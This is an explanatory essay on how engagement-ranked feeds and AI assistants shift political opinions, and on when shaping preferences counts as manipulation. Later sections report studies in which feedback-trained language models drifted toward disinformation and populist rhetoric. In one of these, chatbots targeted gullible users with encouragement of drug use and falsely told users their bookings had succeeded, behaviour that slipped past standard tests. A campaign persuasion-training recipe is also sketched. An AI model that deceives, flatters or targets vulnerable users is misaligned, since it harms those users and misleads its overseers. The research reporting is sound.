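The experiments on Facebook and Instagram took the ranked feed away from people who had been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

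About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed. Those of them who moved to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

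Moving people in the other direction, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had no significant effect on their opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so people who followed the activists will still see their posts after turning the ranking off. The researchers estimated that the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

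This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not follow anyone through the whole process. The people whose opinions changed were still on the ranked feed when they answered the final survey. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from other people, who were already using the ranked feed when the study began. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, and the researchers could adjust only for measured differences.

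Even if the explanation is right, the new opinions may last only while the new posts keep coming. Someone who unfollowed the activists might drift back to her old views, as the simulated users did in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model when they stopped clicking.

The experiment also does not show that optimising for engagement made people more conservative. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favoured popular posts. But its conservative tilt may have come from what was popular on X in 2023 or from other choices by the company. An engagement-based feed on another platform might push people to the left, or in no particular direction.

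### Why the results differ

The results for Facebook and X conflict less than they first appear to. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes when they switched X's algorithm off, and Guess and colleagues found the same in their 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Those 2020 experiments did not test what happens when someone starts using a ranked feed.

The X feeds also contained more politics. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. A change in ranking can therefore affect more political posts on X.

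The results probably also depend on what the researchers changed. The chronological feed on Facebook reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only hostile posts and measured the attitude that those posts were most likely to affect. X's own algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people's opinions on particular issues changed, but their hostility towards the other party did not.

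The length of the studies explains less of the difference between their results. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while Guess and colleagues found none over three months. If exposure time were the main factor, the longer study should have found the larger effect.

All these experiments could also miss effects on society as a whole, because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If engagement ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, those posts reach both the treated and control groups, so comparing the two will not reveal the effect. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, though they could not test this.

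### Writing with a biased assistant

The feed experiments mostly involved posts that people had written. The clearest evidence on AI-generated text comes from studies of writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

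*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. A later version of the paper appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

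Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased. Even those who used none of the suggested text shifted their views, perhaps because people have to read a suggestion before rejecting it. The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, but "their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, told Scientific American.

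Half a point is a large change, but participants took the survey right after the writing task, when the assistant's arguments were still fresh. Many people have no firm opinion about standardised testing, and weakly held preferences are the easiest to change. The results show that people can adopt an opinion from an AI system without noticing, but not that they will still hold it a month later.

The researchers also chose which side the assistant took. A company that trained an assistant on engagement would have no obvious reason to give it a position on the death penalty. The assistant would be more likely to learn to agree with each user, as in Barnes's central scenario. How far chatbots can change votes when researchers instruct them to persuade people is a separate question.

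An assistant can also influence people without arguing for anything. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which positively slanted writing suggestions changed the tone of people's writing, and others in which suggestions changed how people wrote about themselves.

AI systems can influence simple judgements as well. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, researchers asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, people changed their answer about a third of the time, and using the AI made their own judgements more biased. But a judgement about faces has a right answer, so people may have been trying to learn from a system they thought was competent, which is different from coming to want something new.

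### Weeks of talking to a chatbot

A few recent studies have followed people who used chatbots repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested the effects of personalising chatbots. With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, told it more about themselves and found it more useful. This happened in every group, so personalisation cannot be the main reason. Every group used a chatbot, though, so the study cannot show how participants' feelings would have changed without one. People can also grow closer to a chatbot without becoming less interested in other people.

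In two experiments, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This was true even of people who had not initially wanted to talk to an AI, so an existing preference for chatbots does not fully explain the result.

However, participants made that choice immediately after the conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may not last. They then worked with OpenAI to study longer use, in an experiment where people talked to an AI every day for a month about a wider range of personal topics.

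A lasting shift towards AI could still have more than one explanation. Someone who finds that a chatbot helps has learned something about the chatbot, but her underlying wish for comfort may be unchanged. It would be more worrying if she came to find her friends too much trouble. Denton and colleagues cite early research suggesting that flattering chatbots can make people feel less responsible for their part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also warn that people who get used to constant agreement may become less tolerant of the effort that friendships need.

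The evidence that heavy use causes such changes is weak. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different types of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so this may be because people who were already struggling talked to it more.

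### Tastes and values

No good evidence yet shows whether months of engagement-optimised content change what people enjoy. The people who began following conservative activists on X may have developed a new taste for political argument, or the algorithm may have introduced them to accounts they would always have liked. The number of accounts they followed doesn't show which happened. Allcott and colleagues' screen-time experiment doesn't show whether tastes changed either, because it measured how much people used their apps, not what they liked to see there.

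The evidence on deeper values is also thin. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that short conversations can lastingly change people's moral values. This would be a deeper change than any the feed experiments found. But a brief conversation is very different from months of using a product designed to hold attention, and changing someone's moral views is different from changing how they live.

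Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that some commitments are harder to change than others, since seven weeks on X's ranked feed changed people's opinions about current events but not their party allegiance. Slower changes could still have been under way when the seven weeks ended. To detect them, researchers would need to assign people to different feeds for much longer and survey them again months after the experiment ended. They would also need to ask about preferences outside politics, such as how people want to spend their time and with whom.

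## When is shaping someone's preferences manipulation?

Even if a feed did lastingly change what people want, that alone would not make it wrong. Schools change what children want, and parents usually approve. Advertising is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts how the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Michael Phillips later gathered evidence that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power to create desires. An objection to engagement-optimised content therefore needs a test that distinguishes it from good teaching, and preferably from ordinary advertising too.

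A single case makes the tests easier to compare. Nina uses a video app to watch recipes and football. The company rewards its system for minutes watched, and over six months the app shows her more and more clips of her political opponents being humiliated. She dislikes these clips in January, but by June she looks forward to them. Meanwhile, a friend keeps inviting her to political meetings, and she comes to enjoy those as well.

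### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Manipulation differs from persuasion, which offers her reasons she can weigh, and from coercion, in which she knows that someone has taken away her other options.

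One of their examples is a doctor's advert. Showing it to people visiting a health website is ordinary advertising. If the doctor is a psychiatrist and a company shows the advert only to people it suspects are depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst, that is manipulation.

Nina's friend easily passes this test because she invites Nina openly and explains why. The feed seems to do worse, because Nina knows that the app picks clips to keep her watching, but she doesn't know that the clips she disliked in January helped create her taste for them in June.

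But the definition also requires intent, and perhaps nobody intended this. Without that requirement, the definition would cover far too much, including ordinary upbringing. Nina may not know that she likes a kind of music because her parents played it when she was small, but they did not manipulate her by playing it. The requirement may also exclude Nina's feed.

Another difficulty is that disclosing an influence may not stop it from working. Suppose the app tells Nina that it shows her political clips because people who see several of them start to watch for longer. The influence is no longer hidden, but she may come to enjoy the clips just as much. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not stop people's attitudes from shifting. Susser and colleagues accept that telling people about manipulation is not enough to neutralise it. They think a person would also need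 to understand who is influencing her, how and why. With a trained ranking system, even the engineers may not know how it influences her.

Some manipulation is also quite open, such as a teenager's nagging for a new phone or the companion chatbots' pleas to users not to leave. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing, but the teenager probably isn't trying to hide anything.

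*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds the condition of a hidden objective, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards a goal they don't know about. This definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a brand better than it fits Nina's feed, because most people could guess that a video app is designed to keep them watching.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

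Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for an account that could cover systems whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They identified four features that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- **Incentive:** the system earns more reward in training if it changes the person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning for that effect, and not just producing it by chance.
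- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

They do not offer the four together as a definition, and they describe problems with each.

A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering suggests how to look for it. If the system would stop showing Nina humiliating clips once they no longer lengthened her later visits, then it was showing them to lengthen those visits. But the same change in Nina could happen in several ways.

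| How the feed came to favour outrage | Incentive to change her taste? | Intent to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decided that outraged users were more profitable | Yes | Yes, on the part of the staff |
| Training rewarded her total viewing over several months | Yes | Probably, if the system stops when the later gain disappears |
| Training rewarded only the next visit, and some early clips happened to change her taste | Little or none | No |

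Nina ends up with the same taste in each case, but a definition that requires intent protects her in only some of them. Without that requirement, however, a system that did something harmful once while trying actions at random would count as manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, favours including intent because it separates such accidents from a systematic pattern.

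The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way around the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it shows people good reasons to think, feel or act differently. This fits a system trained on minutes watched, whether or not it plans ahead, because its reward doesn't depend on whether Nina has good reason to be angry. But the system is just as careless when it recommends recipes, so Klenk's definition may count the clips that got Nina into baking bread as manipulation, along with the ones that taught her to sneer.

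Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it and does not agree. None of these terms fits Nina on an evening in March, when she knows what the clips are doing to her, wishes she would stop and watches another. She isn't being coerced, because she can close the app. The philosopher Robert Noggle's account fits her case better, because he defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. But by June Nina no longer thinks she should stop, so to call this manipulation Noggle would need to show that her anger or her beliefs are mistaken.

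Whether a change in someone's preferences is harmful is no easier to settle. Suppose Nina has started voting in local elections but has stopped speaking to her brother-in-law. People who share her politics will probably judge this change more kindly than people who don't. Anyone judging it also has to decide what to compare it with, such as a feed of the newest posts, a rival's app or no app at all, because she might have become angrier even without an app.

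Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what pupils believe. A tutoring program has to try to change pupils' beliefs to be useful.

### Would she endorse the change?

Perhaps Nina should judge whether her desires are her own. Many philosophers hold that a person's desire is authentic, or truly her own, if she would endorse it after thinking it over. Susser and colleagues include this condition in their account of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. On this account, Nina does not have to examine all her desires, but she must be able to examine and endorse them.

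On this view, even well-meant manipulation does harm. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it is gone. He would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious, because he could not explain the change.

In June, Nina may not be suspicious. Asked whether she endorses her new taste, she says the clips opened her eyes to what the other side is like. But the feed has changed the standards she uses to judge it. In January she would have said no, but the formal work on changing preferences found that neither the earlier nor the later preferences are a safe standard by themselves.

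It might help to ask Nina about the process instead. Someone could show her the clips in order and explain that the system selected them to lengthen her visits. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover they were manipulated feel "played". If Nina felt that way, she would have a strong complaint. If she didn't mind, her reaction would be harder to interpret, because someone who enjoys outrage may not care how she came to enjoy it.

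Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. If someone approves both times, the change is probably fine. But Nina objects to the change beforehand and approves of it afterwards, and cases like hers worry people most.

Even if the feed did manipulate Nina, she may not have lost her autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock's reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so a claim that she has lost autonomy needs its own evidence. The experiments on Facebook and X provide little of it, because they mostly measured what people thought and felt, not whether they had become worse at thinking things over.

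### Adaptive preferences and political power

Political theorists came to the same problem by asking whether a government should give people what they want. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016, online edition), begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, yet if only satisfied wants count, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust in this way to what is possible for people.

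The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in India who depended on men, often faced violence at home and had few chances to learn skills or be promoted. Some regarded this as normal and did not think anyone had wronged them. A survey of their satisfaction could make the injustice look harmless.

Nina is only partly like the fox, because nobody has put calm political discussion out of her reach. But if her feed stops including it, she may decide it is dull. Researchers could test this by putting good discussions back into her feed for a few months. If she began to enjoy them, her dislike probably depended on what the app offered.

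Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and they calculate the gains from trade as if those preferences were fixed. Cowen (1993) calls this norm "preference sovereignty". If the seller can change the buyer's preferences, the buyer's satisfaction with a purchase is weaker evidence that it made her better off.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a democracy need not accept preferences as given. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* discusses three situations in which he thinks it may depart from them:

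- People can want something as citizens that they do not choose as consumers. For example, they may support serious public television while mostly watching comedies. Similarly, many of the students who used TikTok would have paid for everyone at their university to switch it off.
- Preferences can be a response to unjust conditions or a lack of opportunities, as with the women Nussbaum described.
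- A series of choices can leave someone worse off over a lifetime even though each one seems reasonable. One more clip costs Nina a minute, but her new habit may cost her a friendship.

Power is easiest to see when one side wins an open dispute, and harder to see when one side keeps the dispute off the agenda. The political theorist Steven Lukes adds a third form of power, in which the powerful prevent a dispute from arising by shaping what other people want. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes a passage in which he suggests that this is the "supreme exercise of power". He also allows that it can happen unintentionally.

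Suppose Nina would once have supported a law limiting how the app ranks political videos. Now she cares only about defeating the other party, and neither party proposes such a law. The company has avoided a fight over the law without lobbying anyone.

To call this power over Nina, Lukes must say that it goes against her interests, even though she has no complaint. Critics object that these "real interests" are hypothetical desires, the ones she would have if nobody had power over her. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) explains that an observer then has to judge what those interests are.

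### The paternalism objection

Liberals worry about who that observer would be. Hill's *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* describes two separate arguments against paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. The first is that people know what is best for them, and the second is that they should be able to do what they choose even if they don't. Evidence that people overuse their phones weakens the first argument but not the second. If Nina likes watching her opponents lose, she may have as much right to do so as someone else has to watch boxing.

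The danger is greater when the wants are political. An official who can override inauthentic wants must decide which ones are inauthentic, and may work for the government attacked in Nina's clips. A ruling party could conclude that people are angry at it because they have been manipulated. Definitions based on harm or on real interests give little protection against this.

Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not this is fair, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a sensible warning from it that we should not assume people are being manipulated just because they choose differently from us. We can easily notice outrage in other people's feeds while thinking of our own as a way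 to stay informed.

However, the company is already shaping Nina's preferences through the app, so they will be influenced even if nobody else intervenes. People who defend such influence sometimes argue that all choices have to be presented in some way. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Passengers were bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse him. Likewise, the fact that Nina's preferences will be shaped anyway does not by itself justify a government shaping them, even in a better direction.

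The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether governments would do more damage than companies. Sunstein has conceded little. Friedman's *Response to Sunstein* quotes a list in which Sunstein still says that leading free-market scholars "underplayed the endogeneity of human preferences", meaning how far people's wants depend on their circumstances. He also calls their account of government failure a "fairy tale".

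Some measures, such as letting people set time limits on their own apps, avoid most of the dispute. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people who could set these limits did. Such a tool would let Nina act on her own judgement in March without any official deciding what she should want, but it would not help her in June, when she no longer wants to stop.

### Purpose, method or result?

A regulator investigating Nina's feed could look at what the company meant to do, how its system works or what happened to Nina.

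Purpose is easy to judge if internal messages show that staff set out to make people angry. Without such messages, the company can truthfully say that it only asked the system for more viewing time. Laws differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that US law requires it for financial market manipulation, but UK law does not. Most American laws on deceptive trading do not require intent either, though courts still treat it as key evidence.

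A rule about purpose also gives companies a reason not to investigate what their systems do. In Critch and Russell's X-corp story, nobody checks whether users benefit, so nobody clearly intends the harm. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate recklessly, by trying to get their way without caring how they do it. A regulator that adopted this standard could act against X-corp for ignoring its employees' warnings.

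A regulator would judge the method by examining what the system is rewarded for, how far ahead it plans and whether it targets people when they are vulnerable. The regulator would not have to decide whether Nina's politics are good for her, so the paternalism objection is weaker. But a list of forbidden methods will miss any that a system discovers for itself. The same method also produced both Nina's outrage and her interest in bread, so judging the method alone cannot distinguish between them.

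A rule about results could cover harm from any method, but the regulator would have to define harm and work out what Nina would have been like otherwise. Personalisation makes this harder. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advert, which makes less sense if a company aimed it at one person at a particular moment. The company may also be unable to recover what it showed her.

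The regulator could reduce its own role by relying on what users say before and after a change, as long as someone other than the company asks them. For political content, rules about method seem safest, because they give officials the least say over what citizens should want. Someone would still need to measure results to find out whether those rules worked.

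## How could attention technology become persuasion technology?

The company behind Nina's video app rewards its system for viewing time and has no stake in how she votes, but the same technology could still become a tool for changing political opinions. The system might pick up persuasive tricks while learning to please its audience, or the company might sell its tools to political campaigns. The company's owner might also build an audience with entertainment and later use that audience to win votes.

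### Learning to mislead by pleasing an audience

A model trained to attract attention should learn to write false or inflammatory posts if they attract more of it than accurate ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on feedback from simulated audiences. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing safe and honest behaviour.

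The models wrote two versions of each text: sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

El and Zou trained models on this feedback in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to write more like the version that most of the audience chose. Text feedback also trains the model to predict each person's comments, which can teach it which parts of a message worked. El and Zou then compared each trained model head-to-head with its original version on new material, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

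On the social media task, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of the contests, a gain of 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama trained with the same method won 52.4%, but its share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. A model can become more appealing while producing less disinformation. The two models' disinformation rates started far apart and ended fairly similar, but two models are too few to show whether this is a pattern.

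"Disinformation" here includes small errors, which are bad in a news post but far from a propaganda campaign. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80.

In the election task, disinformation and populist rhetoric increased in both models:

| Model | Win rate against the original | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist rhetoric |
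|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, original | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

For one candidate, the original statement praised a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

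The paper's abstract combines results from two models, so its figures don't show the trade-off for either one. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama with text feedback, but both increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%. These increases are relative, and Llama's rise in disinformation amounts to 1.3 more statements in every hundred.

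"Vote share" also overstates the result. The simulated voters chose between two statements for the same candidate, so even those who would never support her had to pick one. The result shows which statement people with those personalities might prefer, but it doesn't show whether that statement would win her votes.

It is also unclear how much the falsehoods helped. On the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the extra falsehoods may therefore be a side effect of the training. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy of the model on pitches picked at random. Still, training made the models less truthful in most cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

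Only the sales task was also tested on people. They preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate among simulated shoppers. This makes simulated audiences look like a cheap way to test adverts, but people's judgements of a politician may be harder to imitate than their judgements of a watch case.

### Finding the users it works on

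A model that writes one post for everybody has to please the majority, but a chatbot can behave differently with each person. In an experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), simulated users gave a small Llama model a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

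In one setting, users revealed their own opinions when they asked about political topics, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were. This is flattery more than persuasion, because someone who hears that she is right about immigration may become more certain but doesn't change sides. The model also agrees with people who hold the opposite view, so a chatbot like this could harden opinions without helping any party.

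In another, more worrying setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rated sound advice higher, but 2% rated encouragement higher, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice, even when it was not told outright that those users were gullible.

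A company could easily miss such behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the model that targeted the 2% scored about the same as before training. The tests probably contained few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the problem, but in a third setting it led to a subtler one. A chatbot that had to book tickets with a broken tool had learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

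Training a chatbot to change opinions would reward it for finding persuadable users. Williams and colleagues did not combine the two findings by giving a chatbot a political goal and letting it look for such users. Campaigns already try to identify persuadable voters, but each voter would tell a chatbot much more than they tell a canvasser.

The experiment had no real users, and real people may not reveal their weaknesses so clearly. The conversations were also short, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. A system that tried to influence someone's politics over months would need far better long-term training.

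### Selling the tools to campaigns

A political campaign, like a shop, needs to know who might respond, what to tell them and which wording works best. Kuaishou's profile of a young mother who likes bargains was meant to sell household goods, but it would also help a party decide whom to show a promise about childcare costs. El and Zou used the same training method for products and candidates, and mainly changed the source material and the audience's task.

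A political campaign could use AdLlama, Meta's model for writing adverts, to raise funds without a new reward, because a campaign that wants small donations also wants people to click. Meta tested the model on adverts that ask for an immediate response, and Jiang and colleagues include donations and sign-ups in this category, as well as purchases. They say the method suits any task with a concrete measure of performance, and mention online shops, customer support and educational technology, but not politics.

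To change opinions, the campaign would have to replace the click rate with a measure of opinion. It could adapt Meta's method like this:

1. Write several messages about the same issue, show each one to a different random group and show nothing to a control group.
2. Survey everyone a week later, and record how much more support there is in each group than in the control group.
3. Pair up the messages and train a reward model to predict which message in each pair increased support more.
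4. Train a writing model to raise the predicted score, with a penalty for straying too far from the messages already tested.

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, publishers do something similar with random polls. The campaign can rank two messages without the control group, but it then can't tell whether the better one persuaded people or only put fewer of them off.

Getting enough data would be much harder than it was for Meta. Suppose about half the public supports a policy, and message A wins over one more person in every hundred than message B. With 2,000 survey answers for each message, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, so B would wrongly appear more persuasive about a quarter of the time. With 20,000 answers each, this would happen about 2% of the time.

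Meta had already recorded the clicks for its 7 million pairs of adverts. To collect as many pairs through opinion surveys, a campaign would need billions of answers, even if it used each message in several pairs. Far fewer pairs could be enough if the campaign started from a model that already wrote good adverts. It could also ask people for their opinion straight after they read a message, or use simulated voters.

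These shortcuts save money by measuring something other than lasting opinion. Clicks are the cheapest substitute and perhaps the most misleading, because the people who click on a party's advert are probably mostly its supporters. A model trained on their clicks would learn to excite people who already support the party. That could bring in donations and volunteers, but it might put off the undecided voters the campaign most needs to persuade.

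Platforms have restricted political adverts more than commercial ones. TikTok banned paid political adverts in 2019. Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI advertising tools in November 2023. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the European Union in October 2025, when a new EU law on political advertising took effect.

These restrictions make it harder for campaigns to buy a platform's own tools, but a campaign can still write messages with another company's model, post them from ordinary accounts and see which ones spread. This gives it rapid feedback on what people share, though without the platform's precise targeting or controlled tests.

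### Berlusconi's television audience

An owner of attention technology who has political ambitions does not need to buy access to an audience. The best historical test of this is Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, which spread across Italy in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, quizzes and sport, with no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi founded a party, Forza Italia, in December 1993 and won the general election three months later.

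*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared towns that could watch Mediaset early with towns that got it later. In 1985 about half the population could receive a good signal, and by the end of 1990 nearly everyone could. Mediaset had taken over most of its transmitters from local stations, and a town's reception depended partly on the hills between it and the transmitter. Neighbouring towns could therefore have quite different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

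To isolate the effect of the hills, the researchers estimated an equation of this form for each town $m$:

$$\text{vote}_m = \beta\,\text{signal}_m + \gamma\,\text{flat-land signal}_m + \text{controls}_m + \text{area}_m + \varepsilon_m$$

The flat-land signal is the one the town would have received without hills. The controls include terrain, income and education, and the area terms restrict the comparison to towns in the same small district and local labour market. The error term $\varepsilon_m$ contains everything left unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ then measures the effect of having a better or worse signal than one would predict from the transmitters alone.

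A one-standard-deviation increase in the network's 1985 signal strength raised Forza Italia's 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 1.3. Without adjustments for other differences between the towns, the estimate would have been 2.85 points, so those differences explain most of the raw gap. Signal strength did not predict how towns voted between 1976 and 1992, which makes it unlikely that the network had simply reached Berlusconi's natural supporters first.

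The towns with early access had only about three more years of Mediaset than the others, so the network's total effect may have been larger. Durante and colleagues calculate that Forza Italia would have received about 1.5 points less without the entertainment of the 1980s if each year of exposure added the same amount, but nobody knows whether it did. The effect lasted through five elections, up to 2008, as Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) also report in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

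The effect was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when they first got the channels. These age groups watched the most television, but the researchers think it affected them in different ways.

The older viewers became attached to Mediaset and were more likely to watch its news broadcasts when they began in 1991. Other studies found that these broadcasts strongly favoured Berlusconi. So entertainment attracted viewers, and biased news could then influence how they voted.

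The children grew up to do worse in reading and number tests and to take less interest in politics. Forza Italia was especially popular with voters like these, perhaps because Berlusconi spoke more simply than other politicians. But he could not control this influence. In 2013 his advantage in the early towns disappeared, and they gave 0.52 points more to a rival party, the Five Star Movement, led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Years of light entertainment seem to have made some people more open to populists in general, including rivals of Berlusconi, who owned the channels.

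Berlusconi and several of his associates said he had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. He ran partly because he feared a victory for the left, which wanted to reform the media industry and had criticised his network's dominance. This resembles Barnes's scenario in which the makers of companion chatbots use them to sway public opinion when legislators threaten to pass a law. A company can build an audience purely to sell advertising and discover that audience's political value only when its business is at risk.

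An app owner today might find it harder to do the same, because someone who dislikes a video app's politics can open another one. By 1987 Mediaset's audience share matched the state broadcaster's, and there was little else to watch. But an app can show each user different videos, while Mediaset had to show everyone the same programmes.

### Musk, X and Grok

The owner of a ranked feed could tilt it while losing little engagement. Suppose a post attacking the owner's favourite candidate scores 35 for predicted engagement and a post praising the candidate scores 33. A hidden bonus of 3 points for praise puts the second post first, and the company loses only 2 points of predicted engagement. If the post praising the candidate is dull and scores 10, the owner must add more than 25 points, and viewers will start to leave. A tilt therefore loses the least engagement, and is hardest to notice, when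 the owner's side already produces engaging posts.

The best-documented modern case is that of Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. According to Graham and Andrejevic (2024), he reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023 after Joe Biden's post about the Super Bowl did better than his own. Musk then seemed to confirm the story by posting a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another, labelled "Twitter". This is fairly strong evidence that he used the platform's ranking to promote his own posts, but a wish for attention explains it as well as a political aim does.

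Musk endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and gave more than $100 million to a group campaigning for him. After the endorsement, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, while views of other prominent political accounts rose by 57%. Graham and Andrejevic suspect that X changed its algorithm, but accept that nobody outside the company can know. People also had more reason to read Musk's posts, because he had just become one of the most important figures in the campaign.

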